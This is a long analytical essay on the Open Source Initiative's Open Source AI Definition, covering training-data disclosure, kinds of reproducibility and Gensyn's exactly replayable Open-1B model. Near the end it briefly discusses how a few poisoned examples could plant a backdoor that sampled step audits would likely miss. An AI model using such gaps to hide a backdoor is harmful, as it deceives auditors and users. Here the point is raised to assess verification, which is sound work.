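# Must open-source AI be reproducible? The Open Source Initiative's position and its critics

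## What the Open Source AI Definition requires and what "reproducible" can mean

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a nonprofit that maintains the Open Source Definition, the criteria it uses to approve software licences as open source. On 28 October 2024 OSI published a counterpart for artificial intelligence, the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) 1.0. Under the OSAID, the developer of an open-source AI system must release the numbers the model learned in training, the code that produced them and a detailed account of the training data, but not always the data itself. Some participants in the drafting objected that nobody can reproduce a model without its data. OSI replied that reproducibility had never been the purpose of open source.

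OSI adapted the OSAID's four freedoms from the older Free Software Definition: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. A licence can grant all four without making it practical to study or modify the software, because software usually reaches users as compiled machine instructions that people can barely read. So the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, which contains the Free Software Definition, makes access to source code a condition of the freedoms, and defines source code as the preferred form of a program for making changes. The Open Source Definition has the same rule and also bars deliberately obfuscated code. In *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), OSI explains that modification has to be easy because programs cannot evolve unless people modify them. The rule does not mention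 reproducing an identical program.

AI systems have no obvious source code. To train a model, a developer collects data, filters it and converts it into numbers. The training code then takes a model whose weights usually start at random values, feeds it a batch of examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer stops and saves the weights. Nobody wrote those numbers, and reading them reveals little. Someone who wants a different model can train the saved weights further on new examples, or can change the training process and start from scratch, which requires code and data. OSI explains in *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that it began drafting the definition because nobody had a clear answer about which of these is the "preferred form" for modification.

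### What version 1.0 asks for

The OSAID's answer has three parts, and a system needs all of them.

Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must cover all the data, including any that the developer cannot share. It must include the data's origin, scope and characteristics, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it.

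Developers must release the complete source code for training and running the system under an OSI-approved licence. This code includes the filtering scripts, the training settings and the model architecture. The requirement is stricter than the Open Source Definition, which never required developers to release their compilers. OSI argues that the stricter rule is justified because compilers, unlike training code, are standardised.

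Parameters are the weights and other configuration settings. OSI asks for approved "terms" for them instead of a licence, because it is still legally unsettled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights.

A developer who calls only a model's weights open source must still supply the data information and the code used to produce them. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, therefore does not qualify on that basis alone. In OSI's trial evaluation, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Grok did not.

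### Must a developer share data that it can share?

OSI's FAQ sorts training data into four classes by what the law allows. Its demands do not quite match those of the definition.

| Class of data | What it is | Demand in the FAQ | Demand in the OSAID's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, modify and reshare it | Share it | Describe it; list it if it is publicly available |
| Public | Others can inspect it while it stays available | Disclose it and where to get it | Describe it and list where to get it |
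| Obtainable | Others can acquire it, perhaps for a fee | Disclose it and where to get it | Describe it and list where to get it |
| Unshareable | The developer cannot share it for explainable reasons, such as privacy | Describe it in detail | Describe it completely |

OSI writes in its FAQ that open data "must be shared", and it counts "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form for modification, although the definition itself contains no such sentence.

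Often this makes little difference. If an archive already hosts the dataset under an open licence, a link is nearly as good as a copy for as long as it works. The gap between the FAQ and the definition matters for data that the developer made itself. Suppose a company pays people to write 50,000 questions and answers, owns every right in them, and trains on them without publishing them. Neither of the required listings covers them, because they are not publicly available and no third party sells them. The FAQ requires the company to release them, as it does any data that can legally be shared. The definition requires only a description, so outsiders who want to retrain the model get the data only if the company chooses to release it.

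Before releasing version 1.0, OSI conceded in *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments*, its October 2024 post on the first release candidate, that it had not made clear the basic rule that "if you can share the data you must". It said it would look for better wording in the next candidate. *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC2 is available for comments* reports that OSI changed a "detailed" description of the data to a "complete" one after comments from reviewers at the International Telecommunication Union and Samsung. The new wording added no duty to share the data, and version 1.0 kept RC2's data clause word for word.

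Since then OSI has described its rule in both ways. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) says that the OSAID requires the complete training data, or detailed information where distribution is not possible. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted a non-binding vocabulary for AI openness under which "Open Source AI" may lack training data only where sharing is legally or technically impossible. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft it, wrote that the G7 criteria broadly follow the OSAID but "restrict exceptions" to those cases, which implies that the OSAID's exceptions are wider. The looser reading seems the right one to use, because OSI's board approved the definition and not the FAQ, but a developer could reasonably be confused.

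### Three things "reproducible" can mean

The strictest sense of "reproducible" comes from software. In *Definitions*, the Reproducible Builds project, which promotes verifiable software, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate "bit-by-bit identical copies" of the result. This improves security because two strangers who build a program and get identical files know that nobody inserted anything between the source and the download. A model would meet this standard if repeating its training produced the same file of weights, which is hard even for the original developer to achieve.

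In a looser sense, reproducing a model means building what the OSAID calls a "substantially equivalent" system, with different weights but roughly the same behavior. OSI supplies no test for equivalence. It could mean similar scores on standard tests or the same errors and biases, and two models can easily match on scores but differ in their errors. The requirement also applies only to the information provided. Nobody has to show that a rebuild works, and it does not matter whether the skilled person could afford the computers.

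In scientific replication, independent researchers repeat a study to see whether they reach the same conclusion. If one team reports that removing duplicate documents from training data makes models more accurate, another team can replicate that finding with a different model and different documents, without producing a file resembling the original.

OSI declined to require bit-for-bit reproducibility, although a participant had proposed it in the forum thread under OSI's August 2024 announcement of draft 0.0.9. The participant wanted the data clause to let a skilled person recreate "an exact copy", with every random value used in training disclosed. They argued that a substantially equivalent system is a different system, and that accepting one would be like calling Google's Chrome browser open source because the code of its sibling Chromium is public. Another participant asked whether an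 exact copy was even possible. OSI kept "substantially equivalent", and so kept the rebuilding standard. The definition does not mention scientific replication.

### The October 2024 argument

OSI set out its reasons in the release-candidate post, under the heading "A note about science and reproducibility". Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

1. Open source exists so that anyone can fork a system, that is, study and modify it, without needing further permission.
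2. This is why software must come with source code in the preferred form for modification, which gives everyone the same rights and ability to improve it as the original developers.
3. Making software reproducible is not, and never was, an aim of open source.
4. Forking means the same thing in machine learning as in software: being able and entitled to build a system that behaves differently from the original.
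5. The elements that the OSAID requires are enough for such forks, including ones that fix security flaws, improve behaviour or remove bias.
6. Open source therefore only has to avoid impeding reproducibility, and anyone who wants more can add requirements on top, as Reproducible Builds does.

The third premise is sound as a reading of the Open Source Definition, because none of the definition's ten points mentions repeatable builds. The fourth premise is also fair, since someone who wants a model to behave differently does not need an identical one.

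The argument depends more on the fifth point, a practical claim about what engineers need, but the note gives no evidence for it. The fifth point is also hard to reconcile with the second, because the original developers had the data. As an example of a fork, OSI's FAQ describes a third party that drops the non-public data and trains a new system on public data alone. That is certainly a fork, but it is much less clear whether it puts the third party level with the original developer.

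The comparison in the sixth premise seems weakest. Volunteers can make an open-source program build reproducibly because its source code is already public, and the remaining work is mostly on the build process. If a developer withholds training data, only that developer can supply it later. OSI goes further in the FAQ and writes that the data information requirement enables full reproducibility but does not mandate it. That is false for bit-for-bit reproducibility when a model's training data cannot be shared.

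### What OSI had written earlier

OSI had sounded different a few months earlier. Early in 2024 it asked volunteer groups to examine four systems and vote on which components a person needs in order to use, study, modify and share them. Training datasets ranked as "maybe required", below training code and weights. According to OSI's report on the process, OSI then drew an arbitrary line above "maybe required" to test whether a definition without mandatory datasets would still exclude models like Llama. Draft 0.0.8 therefore listed training datasets as optional. The draft's data clause called for enough information to "recreate a substantially equivalent system using the same or similar data".

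OSI responded to readers' complaints in *Explaining the concept of Data information*. It wrote that, for the sake of the freedoms to study and modify, people should get whatever they need to rebuild a system from the beginning. It expected users and developers to be able "to reproduce an Open Source AI" as a result. It compared the release to a recipe that names all the ingredients, where the cook bought them, and how to prepare the dish. A system trained on data licensed from Reddit would still qualify so long as another developer could rebuild an equivalent with Reddit posts from an existing public collection.

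The earlier post treated recreating the system as a means to the freedoms, while the October note treated reproducibility as something separate that others may add. These positions are compatible, because "reproduce" in the earlier post clearly meant rebuilding something equivalent, and the October note was aimed at identical builds and at science. But the note rejects "reproducibility" without saying which kind, and someone who read only the note would not guess that the definition it introduced still requires enough information for a rebuild. The definition's wording did change, though. The release candidate replaced "recreate" with "build" and dropped "using the same or similar data", so version 1.0 no longer specifies what data the skilled person should use.

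### A hospital's model

In a hypothetical example, a hospital trains a model on 200,000 patient records to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from routine blood tests. It releases the weights, all the code, and a full description of the records, including which wards and years they cover, how doctors labelled the cases, and which records it excluded and why. It keeps the records themselves private because the patients never agreed to publication. The release meets the OSAID. Anyone can run the model, inspect the code, train the model further on their own patients' data, and share the result.

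No one outside the hospital can reproduce the model bit for bit. Outsiders can copy the weights file, but they cannot confirm that these records and this code produced it. If the hospital misdescribed its data, or someone tampered with it, outsiders could not detect this by rebuilding the model.

Only organisations with their own patient records can still rebuild the model. In its FAQ, the OSI imagines another hospital assembling a dataset with identical structure from its own records. A skilled university group with the same information but no records could not build anything. Suppose the second hospital treats older people, and its model catches 84% of sepsis cases where the original caught 88%, and misses different kinds of patients. The OSAID gives no way to decide whether that model is substantially equivalent to the original.

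Scientific replication is the kind of reproducibility that suffers least when the original data are unavailable. The second hospital can test whether routine blood tests predict sepsis in its own patients, and a matching result would be stronger evidence than a rerun on the first hospital's data. A different result would be harder to interpret, because the patients may differ or the first hospital's doctors may have labelled cases badly, and finding out which would require the original records.

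### The definition at the end of 2026

Version 1.0 is still in force. The OSI website's menu listed it as the definition on 1 December 2026, when OSI published *ATO 2026* (2026). In its report on the drafting, OSI had said that a committee would suggest changes to the text every quarter, and the notice for a 2025 conference session, All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), mentioned recommendations to OSI's board for steps toward an updated version. The analyst firm RedMonk wrote in 2026 that adoption "has been minimal" and that AI openness has to be defined along a spectrum. Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, had argued in 2025 that open source is a threshold which a system either meets or does not.

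In October 2026 OSI began a series of review meetings, which it announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). The first took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October, and OSI scheduled another for Barcelona on 27 October. It asked participants for their views on the future of the OSAID and to identify where they agree and disagree. In its invitation to the first *Open Source AI Salon* (2026), OSI describes a small group of experts from universities, industry, government and civil society, and asks recipients not to share the link. The meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what they heard but not reveal who said it.

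## Whether training data is a model's source code, and whether it can be shared

OSI gives two reasons for not requiring developers to release training data. First, it argues that people who modify a trained model work from its weights and code, so the data is not part of the preferred form for modification. Second, it argues that developers often cannot legally publish the data they used, so requiring it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. OSI hardly needs the second argument if the first is right, and if the first is wrong, the second shows only that some developers have a good reason to withhold their data.

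### The source-code analogy

Bruce Schneier (2024), a security technologist, rejected the engineering claim in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*. He wrote that "for a neural network, the training data is the source code", because the data programs the model. He granted OSI's point that developers in fields such as medicine cannot share their data, but suggested calling models released without it "open weights".

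According to the Open Source Initiative's FAQ, people often mistake training data for a model's source code. People write the Linux kernel's source code, can read it, and can reliably rebuild the program from it. A model acquires its abilities during training, often unpredictably, and even its creators struggle to repeat the process. These differences are real, but they concern how source code is produced and what it is like to read, while the preferred-form rule concerns what someone would want to have before modifying a program or model. The FAQ says only that data is not what practitioners "necessarily" use for modification, yet it counts legally shareable data as part of the preferred form. This distinction is odd, because whether an engineer would want a hospital's patient records does not depend on whether the patients agreed to publication.

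Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition and co-founded OSI, also regards training data as source code. He told Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, that the old definition works for AI and that OSI should have published a procedure for applying it. He still held this view the following September, according to FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025). His proposal would have avoided a second definition, but OSI would still have had to decide what the preferred form of a model is, which is the question it set out to answer.

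In *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, a participant in OSI's forum considered what would happen if every compiled copy of PostgreSQL, an open-source database, vanished. Anyone with the source code could compile it again. But if every copy of Llama's weights vanished, no outsider could rebuild them. On this view, the weights correspond to the compiled program, and the training data and code together are the source.

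Llama is a poor test case because it fails the OSAID anyway. The hospital's sepsis model passes, but outsiders could not recover that one either. OSI can reply that it promised modification, not recovery. For modification, the analogy with a compiled database is weaker than the critics allow, because hardly anyone edits a compiled database, while people routinely change a model's weights by fine-tuning (training them further on new examples).

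### What the volunteers voted for

OSI's evidence about practice comes from votes its volunteer groups held to rank a system's components. Three groups examined language models (Llama 2, BLOOM and Pythia), and the fourth examined OpenCV, a computer-vision library. The organisers added up the 32 listed members' votes for each component across all four freedoms. According to *Mer Joyce*, OSI's profile of the consultant who ran the process, a component counted as "required" if its total was more than twice the average, and as "likely required" if it was 1.5 to 2 times the average. Training datasets fell below both thresholds, so they were rated "maybe required".

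In September 2024, in the OSI forum thread *We heard you*, Sam Johnston, a developer of the volunteer-built operating system Debian, recounted the votes and got a different total.

| Training datasets needed to | OSI's count | Johnston's recount |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 1 | 6 |
| Study | 13 | 15 |
| Modify | 6 | 6 |
| Share | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 28 |

The difference came from the Llama 2 group, two of whose eight members worked for Meta, the company that makes Llama. Only that group could vote −1, so its members had cancelled votes cast in other groups. The Open Source Initiative later admitted the mistake and apologised in *We heard you*, but according to its final report, a new count without the negative votes gave the same results.

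Both sides may be right. Johnston published vote totals for 27 components, which average 19.6. Training data, with 28 votes, falls short of 1.5 times that average, so it stays "maybe required". But the entry for training, validation and testing code, which OSI had ranked as required, has only 25. Johnston's list also has a separate entry for training code, with 13 votes, and merging the two would put code back above data. Because the order of code and data depends on how the entries are merged, the vote is weak support for the most disputed rule in the definition.

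The error did not change the tally for modification, which was six votes in both counts. Most of the volunteers agreed with OSI that people can modify a model without its training data, but nearly half thought people need the data to study it. Adding the votes for all four freedoms together obscured that result. A component is indispensable if even one freedom requires it. Nobody needs source code to run a program, so by this method source code could easily rank below the compiled file.

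Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist in the Llama 2 group, wrote in the thread that he had voted to require data for both study and modification. He saw a 50/50 split and asked OSI not to claim that the groups had reached consensus. He thought leaving data out was a political decision that OSI was entitled to make. OSI replied that it agreed the votes showed no consensus and had only supplied a hypothesis to test. In its FAQ, however, OSI writes that the community "concluded" what the preferred form includes.

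### Which changes need the data

Developers can make many changes to a model by fine-tuning it. Someone who wants a chatbot to use a different tone, for example, needs the weights, the code and some examples of their own.

Mo Zhou, a Debian developer and member of the Llama 2 group, raised a harder case on a Debian mailing list in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*. If ordinary software shows an unwanted pop-up window, a programmer can delete the code for it and recompile. Zhou argued that if a model starts to produce toxic remarks or advertisements and its developer hides the training data, nobody else can diagnose the fault, fix it and produce an improved model. Zhou calls a model released with hidden training data "ToxicCandy".

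Zhou is right about diagnosis but overstates the difficulty of repair, because further training can often suppress an unwanted behaviour. Suppression is still a weaker remedy than deleting the pop-up code, because an outsider who does not know which examples taught the behaviour cannot easily tell whether it will return under a different prompt.

Removing a source is harder still. Suppose the sepsis hospital finds that one ward mislabelled 9,000 of its 200,000 cases. The hospital can delete those records and retrain, but outsiders cannot, however good the data description is. If the developer has listed the public sources, outsiders can leave out all the private data by gathering the public data and training on that alone. They cannot keep most of the private data and drop only the bad records. A critic in *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* was therefore only half right to argue,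 in answer to OSI's example of a fork that drops all the non-public data, that nobody can remove data from a dataset they do not have.

The data also matters to anyone who wants to improve the training method. In a reply to Johnston's forum post *The Missing Third Leg*, Zhou described a developer who changes the training code, retrains on different data, and gets a better model. The developer cannot tell whether the new code or the new data improved the model.

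OSI's engineering claim therefore seems right for most of the changes people make to a model. But it is wrong when they need to find out why the model misbehaves and remove the cause, which is one of the main reasons programmers want source code.

### Why developers cannot always publish

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) based its legal argument in 2024 on real datasets. The Pile, the text dataset used to train Pythia, had gone offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, which was before the US courts. Sharing it appeared to be legal in Japan, but its legality in the European Union was uncertain. Dolma, the dataset used to train OLMo, seemed to OSI to have the same legal problems, although nobody had sued its maker, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). OSI asked whether a model whose dataset is legal only in Japan would be open source only in Japan, and whether a model would stop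 being open source when its dataset disappeared.

In federated learning, several hospitals can each train a shared model on their own records and send back only the changes to its weights, so no one holds the combined data. A rule requiring developers to release the training set would exclude every such model.

Copyright is the most general obstacle to sharing training data. A participant in the Open Source Initiative's forum pointed out that the EU, Japan and Singapore have exceptions that let developers copy protected works for training. The EU's exceptions do not let them put those works online. So a developer can lawfully train on a web page and tell others exactly which version to fetch so that they can lawfully train on it too, but none of them may republish it. An online dataset also has to be legal wherever people can download it, whereas copying has to be legal only where it happens.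 Training only on public-domain works does not solve this, because their status varies by country. For example, works by US government employees are in the public domain in the United States but under copyright elsewhere, and the earliest Mickey Mouse is free to use in the United States but still protected in Germany.

These are good reasons not to require every developer to republish all of its training data. But they do not show that people can study and change a model as well without its data as with it. They also do not justify an exception this broad, since version 1.0 lets developers withhold even data they own outright.

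### Whether any model needed the exception

In mid-2024, volunteers tested drafts of the definition on 13 systems. The systems that passed were Pythia, OLMo, Google's T5, and the LLM360 project's Amber and CrystalCoder. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. OSI thought that BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass with different licences. It had earlier written, however, that Falcon would fail under any licence because its makers did not share data information.

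The Open Source Initiative does not treat these results as certifications, and they are rough. Most volunteers could not finish their reviews because they could not find the documentation. LLM360 certified itself, and three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for its developer, EleutherAI.

None of the models that passed seems to have relied on secret data. OSI reported in the forum that the builders who release their training and data-processing code "are also the ones who release their datasets". The exception mattered for Pythia, whose makers had published the Pile before the legal trouble. According to OSI's report, the trial was meant to check that the draft rule admitted Pythia and excluded Llama. None of the 13 systems was a medical model, so OSI never tested the definition on the example it cites most often.

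### How small is the niche?

OSI's FAQ predicts that requiring full access to all training data would limit open-source AI to models "trainable only on open data", a niche it calls tiny, but it gives no figures. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) supports the prediction. Open Future, a think tank that had worked with OSI on data sharing, found openly licensed material too scarce and too uniform for training large models, and observed that almost all open projects depend on text scraped from the public web. Even Zhou, who proposed in 2025 that Debian keep models without training data out of its main archive, conceded in an appendix that this would exclude almost every useful existing model.

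The supply of open data was already growing when OSI released version 1.0. Cassel reported that in November 2024 the French company Pleias published a multilingual dataset of more than two trillion tokens, or word fragments, all under permissive licences. The chipmaker AMD had just announced language models with one billion parameters and open training details. In *Position*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) listed many projects that had contributed to usable open-source AI, including Pythia, OLMo and the more recent Marin. They noted that some community-built image models had, at release, matched or beaten similar models from closed laboratories. But they also found that private companies train most of the powerful "open" models and largely fail to give details of the data.

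Whether OSI's prediction holds depends on what "open data" means. If every document must carry an open licence, the prediction looks plausible for large language models, though only a comparison with open-weight models of the same size and date could settle it. If the developer only has to make the data available, the prediction looks wrong, because by OSI's own account the developers of the models that passed its trial had done so. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla, whom BigDATAwire (2024) quoted in OSI's defence, warned against a gold standard that "will not actually be met by any model builder", but several builders had already met the looser standard.

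### Two compromises

In *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, Johnston proposed the looser standard, which requires the data but accepts data that is publicly available without being openly licensed, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of much of the web. The top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework is similar. It requires datasets but accepts them under any licence or none, as a post in the Open Source Initiative's forum noted. Another participant liked Johnston's idea but pointed out that Debian could not host such data even in its section for non-free software, because public availability does not give third parties a right to redistribute.

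This compromise would exclude medical and federated models, and it would not solve the problem of datasets disappearing. Johnston accepts this, writing that a model whose data becomes unavailable drops out of compliance, just as a Linux distribution would if the server with its source code failed. The comparison is imperfect, because anyone with a copy of the source code may put it back online, which is not true of the Pile where sharing it is illegal.

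The other compromise is to use two labels. Karsten Wade, a long-time open-source advocate, suggested "D+" for systems released with their data and "D-" for those released without it. Johnston, who would have preferred a single strict standard, proposed "Open Source AI Lite" for the weaker grade. Shuji Sado, who translates OSI's definitions into Japanese, came to support two tiers because he thought it unfair that models built on the fully released datasets of Japan's National Institute of Informatics should share a name with models that disclose the minimum. Open Future thought tiers would be the easiest solution. OSI rejected the idea, saying people need a clear answer about whether a system complies.

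Two tiers look like the better compromise. The hospital could still qualify for a label without releasing its data, and users could see from the label whether a model's data is available. OSI would have to give up its single threshold, but each label could still have its own strict test.

### Where Debian and the Free Software Foundation stand

Debian, whose Free Software Guidelines were the basis for the Open Source Definition, still has no formal position on models released without their training data. Johnston incorrectly told Cassel in 2024 that Debian had already rejected the OSAID. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records Zhou's proposal that such models do not comply with the guidelines, and eight other developers seconded the proposal. Zhou withdrew it before any vote, explaining in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that members had had too little time to write rival options and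 that nobody knew which existing packages the rule would affect.

That worry was reasonable. *Why you cannot apt install an LLM yet* (Pappacoda, 2025) quotes a Debian developer who had maintained the backgammon program gnubg for the project without giving much thought to its neural-network weights, which would count as lacking source under the proposed reading. Debian's members voted in August 2026 on a different AI question, whether contributors may use AI tools in their work for the project. The winning option in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits such tools.

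The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the four freedoms for software, took a firmer position in October 2024, when it announced that its criteria for machine learning would require the training data, as well as the software, to grant users the four freedoms. It accepted that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold medical records, and that using the resulting system could be "ethically excusable", but it would still call the system nonfree. A post in OSI's forum, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, described this position as very close to OSI's. Zoë Kooyman, the FSF's executive director, soon contradicted this, telling Cassel that the FSF cannot call an application free unless all its training data respects users' freedoms.

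In slides from February 2025, the FSF added that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reported on an April 2026 post in which the FSF criticised licences that forbid harmful uses of AI. In the post, the FSF still counted "complete training inputs" among the things users need in order to control their computing.

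## Why open science asks for reproducibility, and whether training can be repeated exactly

Three days after OSI released version 1.0 of the OSAID, Bradley Kühn (2024) criticised it in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*. Kühn, a long-standing advocate of software freedom, was writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free-software licences. His main complaint was that a developer can satisfy the OSAID without allowing "reproducibility by the public" of the science behind a system, because the definition requires too little disclosure and licensing of training data.

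Kühn was less sure what the right rule would be. He thought public, freely licensed training data was the ideal, and the preferred form for modification, but he did not know whether it was the only way to respect users' rights. He expected a good answer to take at least a decade. So he asked OSI to withdraw the text as a definition and reissue it as "current recommendations", and he announced that he would run for OSI's board on that single issue. OSI argued that it had to move quickly because companies were already misusing the term "open source". Kühn answered that OSI has no trademark on the term and could not stop Meta from misusing it anyway. He also worried that once companies relied on version 1.0, OSI would find it nearly impossible to tighten.

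Kühn's phrase covers several activities. A researcher may want to check a published finding, experiment by changing one ingredient of training, or verify that the declared data produced the released weights, and only the last of these needs a bit-for-bit copy.

### What researchers cannot learn without the data

How much access a researcher needs depends on the research question. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) considers the main kinds of language model research and concludes that downloadable weights are enough for measuring what a model does and comparing it with other models, because the weights stay fixed and no hidden prompt or filter affects the output. This supports the OSI's position, since much research consists of such measurements.

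But if the test questions were also in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and Michaelov and colleagues warn that an unknown overlap can badly confound a result. Even a very detailed description of the data may not show whether there was an overlap, because someone has to search the data itself for the questions. If the hospital from the earlier example had accidentally tested its sepsis model on some of the patients it had trained on, its 88% detection rate would be too high, and nobody outside the hospital could find out.

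To learn how training data shapes a model's behaviour, researchers often need some combination of the data, the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and the gradients (the adjustments that training computes for each weight). They can then see when an ability appeared, or retrain the model without part of the data.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework reserves its highest class, Open Science, for releases that support this kind of work. According to Hatta's *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this class ranks above Open Model and Open Tooling and requires the training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files. Hatta points out that even a complete release, with all 17 components, does not guarantee that someone who rebuilds the model will get identical weights. That is usually acceptable for experiments, because a researcher can train models with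 both the original recipe and the altered one and compare them.

Some developers work this openly on large models. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) announced Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model from the Marin project, and said that all the information needed to reproduce it is public on GitHub and Discord. By the project's own evaluation, Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

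### Why two training runs differ

OSI's FAQ says that even a model's creators struggle to repeat its training. The main difficulty is that computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

In double precision, a common 64-bit format, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1, but 10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) gives 0. Near 10^16 the format can store only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds −10^16 + 1 to −10^16.

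A graphics processor (GPU) adds long lists of numbers by splitting them among thousands of parallel lanes and combining the partial sums. Even with four numbers and two lanes, the way it splits the list matters. The exact sum of 10^16, 1, −10^16 and 1 is 2, but a computer can get three different answers:

| How the hardware adds the numbers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | ((10^16 + 1) − 10^16) + 1 | 1 |
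| Each lane takes two neighbours | (10^16 + 1) + (−10^16 + 1) | 0 |
| Each lane takes every other number | (10^16 − 10^16) + (1 + 1) | 2 |

Different chips split a sum differently, which can change the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Even on a single chip, some programs let each parallel thread add its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order can change between runs. The resulting differences are normally tiny, but each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so two runs drift apart.

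Training also uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. Fixing the seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random sequence, helps only partly, because different chips produce different sequences from the same seed. With ordinary data-loading software, even changing the number of GPUs changes the order in which the model receives its examples.

Developers can control all of this on their own machines. Hatta cites work from 2022 that exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one. The Chinese company Meituan did the same at a much larger scale. Its *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a 560-billion-parameter model and states that every training run was deterministic and reproducible. The slowdown can be small. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), which covers the text model that Omni builds on, reports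 that one deterministic routine ran at 95% of the speed of its ordinary version and another ran just as fast.

So OSI's claim fairly describes common practice, but not a technical limit. Meituan's ability to repeat its own training exactly also does little for anyone else. The company released the model's weights and calls the model open source, but trained it partly on in-house data, so outsiders cannot repeat the run.

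### Open-1B: training that strangers can check

Repeating a training run on someone else's hardware is harder, but a team at the company Gensyn has done it for a small language model. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for about a month.

They ran every operation in the model through RepOps, a Gensyn library that *Verde* (2025) had introduced for settling disputes between computing providers whose results differ. RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every kind of chip and applies the same rules for rounding and for handling extremely small numbers. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every chip gets the same result. The team also fixed the order of the training data, regardless of the number of GPUs, and the order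 in which the machines combine their results.

Gensyn released the full dataset of about 450 billion tokens, drawn from four public collections, along with the training code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. It also published hashes, short fingerprints of the model's state, for individual training steps. To check a step, an auditor loads a checkpoint and reconstructs the examples the cluster used next. A single device then computes the gradients for each of the 48 GPUs in turn and adds them up in the same order as the cluster did. It updates the weights and computes a hash, which should match the published one exactly. The auditor can use an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer.

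At the speeds that Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical training step and more than two years to replay all 80,957. They therefore propose that many auditors each check a few steps. This would quickly expose a developer who had misdescribed much of the data, but it is much less likely to catch a single doctored step. If auditors replay a random 1% of the steps, they have a 99% chance of missing the doctored one. Missing it could matter because, as the team notes, a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates.

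The team also measured how much speed it gave up, by running the same model in PyTorch, the standard training software:

| Software | Tokens per second, 8 GPUs | Tokens per second, 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit arithmetic | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit arithmetic | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit arithmetic (used for Open-1B) | 42,100 | 217,500 |

On 48 GPUs, the version used for Open-1B was about five times slower than PyTorch. Computing a hash at every step, as the real run did, slowed it further, to 169,400 tokens per second. The 8-bit arithmetic recovered some speed but made the model worse. The team trained a 16-bit PyTorch version on the same data in the same order, and Open-1B's prediction error ended about 0.2 higher, on a final value of 2.6. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, although OLMo had ten times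 as much training data.

This overhead will probably fall, since the team has identified faster hashing as its main target. Other work on the same problem includes *CertiSum* (2026), which is about bitwise-identical training across platforms in a 4-bit format.

### Exactly repeatable, but perhaps not open source

Donaghy and colleagues call Open-1B the first fully auditable open-source language model, but they describe RepOps as "proprietary". Gensyn uses the same kind of operators in a tool for running models. Its documentation, *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*, states that the tool as a whole is not open source. Users download the closed components under Gensyn's own licence.

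A model can be exactly repeatable without being open source. If similar terms cover the copy of RepOps that people need for Open-1B, the model arguably fails the OSAID, which requires the complete training code under an OSI-approved licence. The case is not clear-cut, because Pythia passed OSI's trial although its developers trained it on NVIDIA GPUs, whose standard mathematical libraries are also closed. But a closed library is a bigger problem when the purpose is verification, since auditors who cannot inspect it have to trust the company whose work they are checking.

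Exact repetition also cannot show that the training data is harmless. An audit can establish which documents went into the model, but Open-1B's dataset has 332 million of them, and nobody can predict all their effects by reading them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they write that an audit lets people be certain which biases may be present. If an attacker had planted poisoned pages in one of the public collections, every step would still replay exactly. The audit is valuable because it rules out undisclosed data, but people still have to examine the disclosed data in other ways.

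### Should reproducible builds replace copyleft?

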